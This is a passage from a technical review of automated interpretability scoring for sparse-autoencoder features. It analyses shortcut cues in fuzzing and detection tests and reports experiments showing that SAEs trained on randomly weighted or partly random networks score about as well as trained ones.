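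Neuronpedia cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the point where the feature is most active, so the activation peaks on the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3% of them. Fuzzing marks the most active tokens, so nearly every activating passage has a mark on its centre token, while the silent passages almost never do. The rule "yes if the centre token is marked" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models on the same runs. The rule scored higher than Gemini (0.864) on 312 runs and lower on 59. It scored higher than Llama (0.812) on 437 runs and lower on 23.

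These figures depend on a reconstruction. The stored runs include the language models' answers but not the marks, so Chen inferred which version of the scoring code Neuronpedia had used and rebuilt the marks from it. That code restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time, so it marks every silent passage of a feature in the same places, which would change with a different seed. When Chen instead assumed that the marks on silent passages fell at random, the centre rule scored 0.880 against 0.838 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a significant difference ($p = 0.16$). The study is also a single-author preprint, and its code won't be public until publication, so outsiders can't yet check the reconstruction in full.

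The number of marks is a safer basis for a rule. In an activating passage, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. For silent passages, it calculates the average number of tokens with any activation in the activating passages, rounds up, and marks that many tokens. As a result, silent passages have 3.6 marks on average and activating passages have 1.9. A rule that answers "no" whenever a passage has the number of marks given to silent ones reached 0.969. This rule doesn't depend on the seed, because the stored activations and the marking procedure determine the counts. Neuronpedia says the test highlights random tokens in silent passages "with the same proportion" as in activating ones, but the rebuilt counts contradict this.

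### Where the cues appear

Chen examined four public sources of test data and found three kinds of cue: the position of the strongest activation, the position and number of the marks, and the order of the passages. The cues present vary by source.

| Test data | Strongest activation | Cue used by the rule | Rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Centre of 17 tokens in 91.3% of activating passages | Mark on the centre token | 0.979 | 0.838 |
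| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | Anywhere in 127 tokens | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default settings | No fixed place in 32 tokens | Mark on the 25th token | 0.978 | No stored runs |
| SAEBench | Centre of 21 tokens in 90% | No marks to read | – | – |
| OpenAI's neurons | No fixed place | Order of the passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The last row gives simulation scores, which are correlations; the others give balanced accuracy on fuzzing.

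Neuronpedia's newer Gemma runs use much longer passages, which removes the position cue, so the centre rule scored only 0.552. But counting marks worked even better than on GPT-2, because the silent passages averaged 19.9 marks and the activating ones 9.2. This result comes from only 27 runs on 12 features.

Delphi's default settings no longer centre the passages. (The setting's name is reversed, so turning on "center examples" leaves them uncentred.) Delphi always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a silent passage, whereas only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there. When the passages are centred, the strongest activation also falls on the 25th token, so this cue disappears. A rule that uses the last token then identifies the activating passages with a balanced accuracy of 0.994, although Chen chose that rule after seeing the data. Chen also found that 10 of delphi's 50 test passages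 for each feature had already been given to the explainer, which could inflate the score of an explanation that fits only those examples.

Cropping matters for simulation as well. On the GPT-2 features, always predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for the others gave a mean correlation of 0.732. To see how a fixed guess can score so high, suppose that a feature is active only on centre tokens. Let $\pi$ be the share of all tokens that are centre tokens, and $\kappa$ the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean. The guess then scores

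$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}} .$$

With 17-token passages, $\pi = 1/17$. If a feature has an activation of 1 only at the centre token in twenty passages and is inactive in five others, its activation at the centre has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so $\kappa = 0.5$. The guess then scores 0.89, whatever the explanation. It does worse on real features because they are active on other tokens too.

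*SAEBench* (2025) avoids the mark cues by using detection. Its passages are centred, but the scorer sees them without marks, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) confirms. But ten of the fourteen test passages for each feature are random, and SAEBench reports plain accuracy, so always answering "no" scores about 0.71 if the feature is inactive on the random passages. The mean of 0.839 in Chanin's audit should therefore be compared with 0.71 instead of 0.5. His random-encoder control scored 0.694, no better than always answering "no".

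The order cue comes from the top-and-random test sets that OpenAI used in 2023 to score neurons in GPT-2 XL. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that including so many of the strongest passages introduces bias, but note that it reduces noise with little computation. OpenAI's files list the five strongest passages first. On a sample of 400 neurons, Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for every other token. This rule scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. GPT-4 never saw the order, so it cannot have used this rule. The result shows how much of the score depends on distinguishing active passages from silent ones.

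A small case makes the point. Take "The report is due on Friday", with activations $(0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 6)$, and add a silent passage of six tokens. A scorer that predicts 2 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second has no idea which words matter, but its correlation with the true activations is 0.45. This is the best possible score for any prediction that stays constant within each passage. To calculate it, let $T$ be the sum of the squared differences between each token's activation and the overall mean, here 60. Let $B$ be the same sum after replacing each activation with its passage's mean, here 12. The limit, which Chen calls $\eta$, is

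$$\eta = \sqrt{B/T} = \sqrt{12/60} \approx 0.45 .$$

For OpenAI's neurons, $\eta$ averaged 0.288.

The whole simulation score can be split in a similar way. Suppose the scorer instead predicts 6 for "Friday" and 0 for all other tokens, which gives the 0.67 of the earlier example. For each token, multiply the true activation's distance from its passage mean by the prediction's distance from its own passage mean. These products add up to 24. Doing the same with the distances of the passage means from the overall means, once for every token, gives 6. If $\hat T$ is the sum $T$ calculated for the predictions, here 33, the score is

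$$\frac{24}{\sqrt{T\hat T}} + \frac{6}{\sqrt{T\hat T}} = \frac{24}{\sqrt{60\times 33}} + \frac{6}{\sqrt{60\times 33}} \approx 0.54 + 0.13 .$$

The 0.54 comes from choosing the right token within the first passage and the 0.13 from the difference between the passages.

### The most that marks can give away

How well can any rule do if it reads only the marks? Let $s$ be what the rule reads, for example the number of marks in a passage. Write $p_+(s)$ for the share of activating passages with the value $s$, and $p_-(s)$ for the share of silent ones. Every such rule amounts to a list $A$ of values on which it answers "yes". It is right on the activating passages whose value is in $A$ and on the silent passages whose value is not, so its balanced accuracy is

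$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac12\Big(\sum_{s\in A}p_+(s) + 1 - \sum_{s\in A}p_-(s)\Big) = \tfrac12\Big(1+\sum_{s\in A}\big[p_+(s)-p_-(s)\big]\Big).$$

To make the last sum as large as possible, $A$ should contain every value that is more common among activating passages and no value that is more common among silent ones. The resulting maximum is the total variation distance, TV, between the two distributions. Each distribution adds up to 1, so the positive and negative differences cancel, and TV is also half the sum of their absolute sizes:

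$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_s |p_+(s)-p_-(s)|, \qquad \mathrm{BA}\le \tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV}).$$

A rule that sometimes flips a coin is a mixture of fixed rules, so it can't beat the best of them.

In an invented run whose marks roughly follow Neuronpedia's pattern, twenty activating passages have an average of 1.9 marks each, and five silent passages have four marks each.

| Marks in the passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
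|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Share, $p_+$ | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Silent passages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Share, $p_-$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total variation distance is $\tfrac12(0.40+0.35+0.20+0.95) = 0.95$, so no rule that only counts marks can score above 0.975. The rule "yes unless there are four marks" reaches this limit because it is right on 19 of the 20 activating passages and all five silent ones.

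Giving silent passages the right average number of marks would not solve the problem. Suppose each silent passage had two marks, close to the average of 1.9. The distance would then be $\tfrac12(0.40+0.65+0.20+0.05)=0.65$, and the rule "yes unless there are two marks" would still score 0.825. EleutherAI's 2024 description of fuzzing uses such a fixed average for its wrong markings. The limit falls to 0.5, or chance, only when the full distributions are the same. Chen derived a way of placing marks that would achieve this for every rule based on marks, but did not build or test such items.

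This limit applies only to rules that don't use the text. A language model that also reads the passage can score higher, and it may ignore the pattern of marks.

### Whether language models use the cues

The centre rule outscored the language models, which shows that a high score is possible without reading the explanation, but also suggests that the models did not fully exploit the rule. A model that followed the centre mark would have scored about 0.98 on the rebuilt items, not 0.84. EleutherAI had also found in 2024 that its scorer completely failed to recognise wrongly marked passages, though those were activating passages marked at random places.

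Chen tested more directly whether language models follow the centre rule, using items from the first 50 features in Neuronpedia's index on which the rule gives the wrong answer. Eleven were activating passages with no mark on the centre token, which the rule rejects. Three models correctly accepted nine, nine and ten of them. All three also rejected the five non-activating passages that had a mark on that token. The models therefore don't seem to follow the rule, but sixteen items per model are too few to rule out occasional use.

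There is more reason to suspect that the models use the number of marks. All three were somewhat more accurate on features where counting marks works well, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The models may be responding to the count, or the models and the counting rule may both do well on features with a few sharp activations. Chen's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found that a language model can pick up such a cue in a different task. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, they examined an SAE trained on Boltz-1, which predicts protein structures. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 five short stretches of protein, four of which activated a feature, and asked it to find the odd one out. If they had placed the odd one's marks at random, a rule that only looks for an unmarked centre would have succeeded 80.4% of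 the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They instead copied real marks from another stretch that activates the feature, which reduced the rule's success rate to 20.4%.

Copying the marks still left slightly different numbers of them in each stretch. Claude was right in 48% of the trials where the odd stretch had the most unusual number of marks, and in 32% of the others. This accuracy gap persisted when Jedryszek and Crook compared trials for the same feature, so easy features can't explain it. But it added only about 3 percentage points to Claude's overall accuracy, which was 34.3%. Fuzzing gives the scorer an explanation and a different question, so the effect there may be larger or smaller.

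Training a scorer on items with cues is riskier than using a general language model. Chen trained a small text encoder on Neuronpedia's passages from 360 features to predict which tokens are active. On 100 other features, it scored 0.526. The same network trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. This network still read the passages, so some of its score may come from learning which kinds of word tend to activate features. But the version trained with explanations fell to 0.193 on passages without the position cue, which suggests much of what it had learned was specific to the original test data.

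### Scores on clean passages

To test whether a scorer can do well without the position cue, Chen built new test passages for 49 of the GPT-2 features. Each feature has about five 64-token passages containing an activation, placed at a random position, and five random passages, all cut from web text. Always guessing the centre token now scored 0.003, and the best single position for all features, chosen using the answers, scored 0.015. The feature is still active in some passages and mostly inactive in others, so a prediction that used only each passage's true mean activation would score 0.166.

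The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe AI released it in early access in September 2026. Jev rated each token on a ten-level scale for how well it fitted the explanation, and Chen used the average level, weighted by Jev's probabilities, as the predicted activation.

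There is good evidence that Jev used the explanations. Its mean simulation score was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them so that each feature had another feature's explanation. The right explanation scored higher on 46 of the 49 features. Ranking tokens within passages contributed 0.285 of the 0.331, so Jev was doing more than recognising which passages were active.

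Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so it used the explanations too, though less well. A rule that picks the best position separately for each feature, again using the answers, scored 0.171, and Llama beat it on only 25 of the 49 features. This comparison is harsh because no real scorer has access to the answers, but it shows that 0.194 is a modest score.

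Detection gives a similar result even on Neuronpedia's original passages. Jev reached a balanced accuracy of 0.803 on those passages without marks when given the right explanations, and 0.504 when given shuffled ones. Hiding the marks removes the cues that fuzzing rules use, and Jev's answers depend almost entirely on which explanation it is given.

TypeSafe AI has not disclosed Jev's design or training data, so it is unclear why Jev does well or whether it would do equally well on other features. Chen, who reports no affiliation with the company, presents Jev's result only as proof that a scorer can pass the test. In an independent study, *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), Jev labelled 7,977 items for $0.21. It was more accurate than four of six similarly cheap open language models and less accurate than the other two, on a measure that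 weights all categories equally. Chen also tested two open models from the Laya family, which use the same fixed-answer approach, on OpenAI's neurons, and they did no better with the right explanations than with shuffled ones. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) found that a Laya model can choose an answer by its name and ignore its definition. Jev's result should not be generalised to other models of its kind. Llama's result is similar but smaller, and it is easier for others to check.

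On OpenAI's neurons, Jev scored 0.197 and GPT-4 scored 0.160. Of the 0.037 difference, 0.027 came from separating active passages from silent ones, and only 0.010 from choosing tokens within them. Jev had no detectable lead when rank correlation replaced the usual Pearson correlation. GPT-4's figures date from 2023, and Chen tested no current closed language model, so the clean-passage results don't show how well the best available scorers would do.

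### Whether the cues change the ranking

A cue that raised every feature's score by the same amount would inflate the scores without changing the ranking. Chen tested whether the cue changed the ranking, using Jev's simulation scores for the same 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages and on the clean ones. Before the analysis, Chen decided to count the cue as harmful only if the Neuronpedia scores tracked the success of the centre-token guess significantly more closely than they tracked the clean scores.

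Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages ranked the features more like the clean scores did (rank correlation 0.732) than like the centre-token guess did (0.512). Jev's mean score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on the clean ones, and the score dropped on 44 of the 49 features. This drop is not purely an effect of the cue, because the clean passages are also longer and a larger share of them are random text.

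A rank correlation of 0.732 still allows considerable reordering. When Chen split each set of passages in half, the rankings from the two halves agreed much better, with ceilings of 0.925 and 0.888. So noise within each set doesn't seem to explain all of the disagreement between the sets, though differences in length and composition might. These rankings are also far more stable than the simulation rankings of van der Ben and colleagues, possibly because Chen kept each explanation fixed and had the scorer rate every token.

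Chen also compared alternative explanations of the same feature. For 36 of the 49 features, the same explanation scored best on both Neuronpedia's passages and the clean ones. Two halves of a single set gave different best explanations about as often as the two sets did, so ten passages per feature were too few to show whether the cue affects which explanation scores best.

The harm criterion was not very sensitive. Chen tried it on artificial scores that mixed the clean ranking with the effect of cropping in known proportions. It first detected harm when cropping had a weight of 0.6, and detected it every time only at 0.7 and above. With 49 features from one SAE, a cue could therefore have moved many features up or down the ranking without the criterion detecting harm.

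## Explaining features from networks that were never trained

The cues that Chen found are in the test passages. A separate doubt concerns the network, because a feature could have a correct explanation and a high score even if the network had learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on language models whose weights, the numbers that training normally adjusts, were random. These features scored about as well as features from trained models. The paper first appeared in January 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published it in 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

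A method meant to show what a network learned should give a different result for a network that learned nothing. This test trains the autoencoder as usual, but on a network that was never trained, whereas *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* fixes parts of the autoencoder at random values.

### Three random networks and a control

The experiments used five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model first looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for every token. Each layer then adds its output to that vector in turn. The running total is called the residual stream, and the SAEs learned to reconstruct it.

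Heap and colleagues compared each trained model with three random versions. In the fully re-randomized version, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. The second version kept the trained embeddings and the matrix that turns the final vector into predictions, but randomized everything else. The third used the weights that Pythia's developers published from before its first training step.

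They also needed a control in which explanations should fail, so they kept all the trained weights but replaced the embeddings with fresh Gaussian noise at every token. The word "security", for example, had a different vector each time it appeared.

The SAEs used TopK, with $k=32$ active features per token. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation vector had entries, or 32,768 features for Pythia-70M and more than 200,000 for Pythia-6.9B. Heap and colleagues trained each one on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, a large open text collection. They trained SAEs for every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B.

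They drew 100 features at random from each SAE and used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B to write explanations and score them by fuzzing and by detection. They reported the scores as AUC. With 100 features per SAE, the mean score has a standard error of about 0.01, so the unreliability of single-feature scores that van der Ben and colleagues measured matters little here.

### Scores by model size and layer

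At all five sizes, the trained network and the three random ones had similar fuzzing and detection scores, while the control stayed near chance. Scores rose with model size for every version except the control. In the three smallest models, scores fell from earlier to later layers. They did not decline this way in Pythia-1B, and in Pythia-6.9B only the trained network's scores dropped in the later layers.

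Heap and colleagues show most of these results as curves, but for Pythia-6.9B they also print the individual scores of two randomly chosen features per SAE. That gives 16 features for each version of the network. Averaging the fuzzing scores over the earlier and later halves of the network gives:

| Network | Layers 0–12 | Layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 |
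| Fully re-randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Weights before training | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Each average covers only eight features and has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, so the gaps between the random networks are too small to be meaningful. The drop in the trained network is large enough to take more seriously, and it matches the decline in the full samples. In the later layers, features from a network never trained on text seem easier to explain than features from the trained one.

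The control also makes it unlikely that the marks explain the random networks' high scores. The scoring code comes from the same EleutherAI pipeline in which Chen found that the marks can give away the answer. The code marks the control passages in the same way, so a scorer that relied on the marks instead of the explanations should have done well on them too. The scorer averaged 0.49 over the 16 control features.

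Heap and colleagues varied the SAE settings to test whether poor SAEs could explain their results. On Pythia-160M, varying the number of features from 16 to 128 times the vector size, with $k$ at 16 or 32, did not change the order of the networks. Ten times as much training data gave similar results on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. On Pythia-1B, they also tried a very small SAE, with twice as many features as dimensions and four active per token. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE, but its autointerp scores were similar. Cutting the training data to a million tokens did make the scores fall sharply with depth, so the scores do depend on some properties of the SAE.

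Measures of reconstruction were no better at separating trained networks from random ones. The control was usually much harder to reconstruct than the other four versions. The two re-randomized networks resembled the trained one more closely than the network with Pythia's original starting weights did. Heap and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the size of the weights, which re-randomizing preserves but returning to the starting weights does not. One common measure, how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, can't be used for this comparison because a random network predicts text very badly either way.

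### What a random network passes on

A random network receives the same vector every time the token "vegetables" appears, even though it has learned nothing about vegetables. The layers add to that vector instead of replacing it, so a trace of the token remains after the last layer. What the random layers add also depends on the token in a fixed way, mixed with some influence from earlier tokens.

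Language is also sparse before a network processes it. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and each position in a text holds one of them. That token can be written as a vector $\mathbf{z}$ with 50,000 entries, all zero except for a single 1. Its embedding is $E\mathbf{z}$, where each column of $E$ is the vector for one token, and a layer that multiplies the embedding by random weights $W$ gives $WE\mathbf{z}$. Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions that represent the tokens but doesn't change $\mathbf{z}$. An SAE with one feature for each column of $WE$ could reconstruct the result with a single active feature per token, and SAE training rewards this kind of solution.

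The printed examples fit this account, and their explanations are correct. In layer 24 of the fully re-randomized Pythia-6.9B, one feature is active only on the word "vegetables". The explainer identified the word, and its explanation scored 0.960. In layer 28 of the network that kept its embeddings, the explanation of a feature for the ampersand scored 1.000. A third feature, in the network with Pythia's starting weights, is active on the dollar sign, and its explanation scored 0.937.

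The comparison with the control shows that the explanations depend on each token having a consistent vector rather than on trained weights. They work for the fully re-randomized network, which has consistent token vectors but no trained weights, and fail for the control, which has trained weights in every layer but no consistent token vectors. Keeping the trained embeddings in the re-randomized network made no visible difference.

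Many features of the random networks are active on several tokens with nothing in common. The explanation of one such feature mentions the year 2009, "governor", "achieved" and the ending "-ceiver", as in "receiver", and this explanation scored 0.979. A list like this can score well in fuzzing because the scorer only has to check whether the marked token is on it. But most people who call a feature interpretable mean that a single idea connects the places where it is active.

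A few of the high scores are odd. One explanation, "Polite expressions of gratitude, commonly used in informal written communication", scored 0.946, but in the five passages printed beside it the feature is active on the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and "Découvrir". The printed data don't show whether the explainer was given other passages, in which people were saying thank you, or whether the scorer somehow did well with a wrong explanation.

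### Preserving sparse structure or creating it

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses about where the sparse structure in random networks comes from. Either the input already contains this structure in superposition and a random network preserves it, or the random network amplifies it and may even create it from input that had none.

They argue for preservation with a simple model. Suppose a few active features $\mathbf{z}$ generate the data through a matrix $D$ with fewer rows than columns, plus a little Gaussian noise:

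$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma).$$

Multiplying by any weight matrix gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}, \qquad W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,W\Sigma W^{T}).$$

This has the same form as before, with the same sparse $\mathbf{z}$ but new directions $WD$ and differently shaped noise. An SAE could no longer tell two features apart if $W$ squashed their directions together, but a large random matrix rarely does that. This argument covers only multiplication, and real networks also apply non-linear steps such as ReLU. Heap and colleagues therefore passed three sparse features, squeezed into two dimensions, through a small random network with one hidden layer. The input points formed a star with one arm per feature. The output kept these arms and had fewer points between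 them, which hints at amplification.

For a more systematic test, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. An SAE trained directly on these data recovered the features almost perfectly if its sparsity penalty was in a suitable range. Once the data had passed through the random network, there were no known features to compare with, so they used an indirect measure: how sparse an SAE's activations can be while it still explains a given share of the variance. For comparison, they used Gaussian data with the same mean and spread but no sparse structure.

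Before the data passed through the random network, the SAEs needed far less activity to explain the superposed data than the Gaussian data. Afterwards the difference nearly disappeared, because the output was fairly sparse for both datasets. Similarly, GloVe vectors, a standard set of real word vectors with up to 300 numbers per word, were only a little sparser than matched Gaussian noise, and both became sparser after a random network. These tests suggest some amplification, though Heap and colleagues leave open which process dominates in a full-sized random transformer.

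Amplification explains why an SAE can reconstruct the activations of a random network from a few active features, but it can't explain the autointerp scores by itself. A good explanation also requires those features to follow the text, and the network gets information about the text only from its input. If the input were unrelated to the text, any structure the network created from it would be unrelated too, and no description of the text would predict it. The control, whose input is noise, supports this, although its layers are trained rather than random. The high scores therefore depend on the preservation of token identity.

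### Measuring how many tokens a feature covers

If random networks mostly yield features for single tokens, a measure of how many different tokens a feature covers should separate them from trained networks. Heap and colleagues used entropy for this. For each feature, take the strongly activating passages that the explainer saw and add up the activation on each distinct token $t$, which gives a total $A_t$. Dividing by the grand total turns these into shares, and the entropy is

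$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t, \qquad p_t = \frac{A_t}{\sum_u A_u}.$$

A feature that is active only on "vegetables" has one share of 1 and an entropy of 0. Suppose that the deadline feature from the earlier examples has a total activation of 12 on "deadline", 6 on "due" and 6 on "Friday". The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and with logarithms to base 2 the entropy is

$$H = 0.5\times 1 + 0.25\times 2 + 0.25\times 2 = 1.5 ,$$

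which is what about 2.8 equally active tokens would give, since $2^{1.5}\approx 2.8$. Heap and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithm or any rescaling, so their values can be compared with one another but not converted into numbers of tokens.

Averaging the printed entropies of the same 16 features per network gives:

| Network | Layers 0–12 | Layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
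| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fully re-randomized | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Weights before training | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The trained network looks much like the random ones in its earlier layers. In later layers, its features spread over many more tokens, while the random networks' features do not. The full samples show the same pattern, which is the clearest difference between trained and random networks in the study.

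High entropy alone doesn't show that a network has learned anything, because the control has high entropy everywhere. Its features respond to noise and are active on unrelated tokens. Features with both high entropy and a high score are informative, because one explanation correctly covers many different tokens. Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against score and found such features only in the trained network. In the random networks, features that covered more tokens had worse explanations.

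The printed features show the same pattern. Four of the 16 from the trained network have an entropy above 0.4 and a fuzzing score above 0.8. One of them, in layer 16, is active in passages about funerals. None of the 48 features from random networks reaches an entropy of 0.4.

Entropy is still a crude measure, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that it measures abstraction directly. It ignores context, so a feature that is active on "the" only in legal documents would have an entropy of zero, even though a random network is unlikely to single out legal documents. Entropy can also be high for a feature that is not very abstract. A layer-28 feature of the trained network has a fairly high entropy of 0.423, but all five of its printed passages are about the company Procter & Gamble. It covers several tokens because a tokenizer breaks the name into pieces, which is not really abstraction in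 the usual sense.

That feature also suggests why the trained network's scores fall in later layers. A person who reads the five passages recognizes the company at once, but the explainer wrote "Short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", which scored 0.713. Another late feature is active on the names of actresses, among them Angelina Jolie, Olivia Colman and Lena Dunham. The explainer described it as parts of surnames, which scored 0.900 despite leaving out that the names belong to actresses. At least some of the low scores in late layers may come from an explainer that looks at the marked tokens and overlooks what the passages are about. This weakness doesn't affect features for single tokens, which gives random networks an advantage.

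### Cases where the scores did separate them

*Towards Monosemanticity* had earlier reached a different conclusion. It compared a trained one-layer model with the same model given random weights, and its autointerp scores distinguished the two, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. Bricken and colleagues found single-token features in both models but could make little sense of the random model's other features. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

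The two results are closer than they seem, because in the Pythia experiments the gap between trained and random networks was wider in the small models and shrank as the models grew. One possible reason is the size of the SAE. With 32,768 features, the SAE for Pythia-70M can't give each of 50,000 tokens its own feature, so in a random network some features have to combine unrelated tokens. An SAE with over 200,000 features has room for every token. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues used had only a few thousand features. But size can't be the whole reason, since on Pythia-160M an eightfold change in the number of features hardly affected the comparison. Another possible reason is that Bricken and colleagues took their activations from a layer of neurons, after a non-linear step, while the Pythia experiments used the residual stream, which carries the embedding forward directly. Nobody seems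 to have tested the two explanations against each other.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models that had learned from records of chess and other board games. These SAEs did much better than SAEs trained on versions of the same models with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case, because its sparse units, the words, already line up with meanings. A chess move such as "knight to f3" does not specify where the other pieces stand, so a network has to combine all the moves so far to represent the board. Random weights won't do that in any useful way.

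This suggests that the result depends on how much of what researchers look for is already in the individual token. A random network is hard to beat when the token is nearly enough to determine the answer, as with "vegetables", but it should do badly when the answer has to be computed from many tokens. Fuzzing and detection tests on randomly chosen features of a language model include many cases where a single token is nearly enough.

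### What a high score is evidence for

A high fuzzing score is evidence that a feature came from a trained network to the extent that trained networks produce such scores more often than random ones. Among the printed features of Pythia-6.9B, 7 of the 16 from the trained network (44%) had a fuzzing score of 0.9 or more, as did 23 of the 48 from the random networks (48%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is about 0.9, so learning that a feature scored 0.9 or more should barely change one's belief that it came from a trained network. The samples are too small to estimate the ratio precisely, but it would have to be several times larger for a high score to be good evidence of learning.

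The entropy results show that SAEs do not find the same things in trained and random networks, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject the claim that they do. Two groups of features can have the same average score for different reasons, so the average score can't establish what kind of features they are.

The explanations can still be true. "The word 'vegetables'" fully and correctly describes when that feature is active, and it would be just as true of a feature in a trained network. The finding that SAE features are interpretable on average still holds as a claim about where features are active, but it is less interesting because it partly reflects the fact that text consists of words. Interpretability scores don't support the claim that the model uses a feature, since features from a random network score just as well and the network does nothing useful with them.

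Cunningham and colleagues tested all their alternatives to the SAE on the same trained network, so they could not tell whether training affected the scores. Comparing trained and random networks tests this, and it takes little compute for small models. Heap and colleagues needed about an hour on a single graphics processor for each version of Pythia-70M or Pythia-160M, compared with 70 hours for each version of Pythia-6.9B. The results so far cover one family of language models, one text collection and one model as both explainer and scorer. A stronger explainer that identified Procter & Gamble might raise the trained network's scores in the later layers without changing those of the random networks.

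## Explaining features from autoencoders with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomized the network and trained the autoencoder as usual. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues instead kept a trained network and stopped part of the autoencoder from learning. If an SAE with random parts scores as well as a normal one, a high score is poor evidence that training found the right features. In their abstract, they report such a match, with an interpretability score of 0.87 for these baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. But the baselines that came this close had encoders that learned normally, and the encoder is the only part of an SAE that autointerp measures.

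### Three constrained autoencoders

Each feature of a modern SAE has two directions. The encoder direction determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction is what the SAE adds to the reconstruction when it is. Korznikov and colleagues constrained these directions in three ways:

- In the frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions keep their random starting values while everything else learns.
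- In the frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder directions stay random, and only the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- In the soft-frozen SAE, the decoder directions may move during training, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder learns freely.

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

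The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where each activation vector has 2,304 entries and each SAE had 73,728 features. Korznikov and colleagues also tested layer 19 of the same model and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where the SAEs had 131,072 features. They trained every SAE on 500 million tokens of web text, which took about 12 hours on one GPU. The trained SAEs and the baselines shared starting values, data order and settings. The two main designs were BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

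### Which baseline matched the trained SAE

For the interpretability test, Korznikov and colleagues drew 200 random features from each SAE, excluding any active on fewer than one token in a million. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation based on up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A second copy of the model then read the explanation and 100 test passages, and predicted which passages activated the feature. Fifty of the passages activated it, at varying strengths, and the other fifty were chosen at random from passages that did not.

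The detection score is the share of correct answers. Always answering "no" scores 0.5 because the feature is inactive on half the passages.

These are the results for the BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active features per token:

| SAE | Interpretability | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.90 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
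| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.88 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | Plotted, no mean in the text | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | About 30% of features above 0.7 | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explained variance measures reconstruction. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation vector.

The soft-frozen SAE, the least constrained of the three, scored within 0.02 of the trained one. If single-feature scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1, a gap of 0.02 between two samples of 200 features is about two standard errors, so this small difference could be real or noise.

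The abstract does not say which baseline scored 0.87, but it can't be the frozen encoder. Suppose that the 30% of its features above 0.7 all had perfect scores and that the rest scored exactly 0.7. The mean would then be

$$0.3\times 1 + 0.7\times 0.7 = 0.79 .$$

The true mean must be lower than this, unless "about 30%" is very approximate. The 0.87 therefore comes from an SAE with a trained encoder.

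Similarly, because no score can exceed 1, the fully trained SAE's mean of 0.90 requires at least two thirds of its features to score 0.7 or more. Fixing the encoder at random therefore cut the share of well-explained features by more than half.

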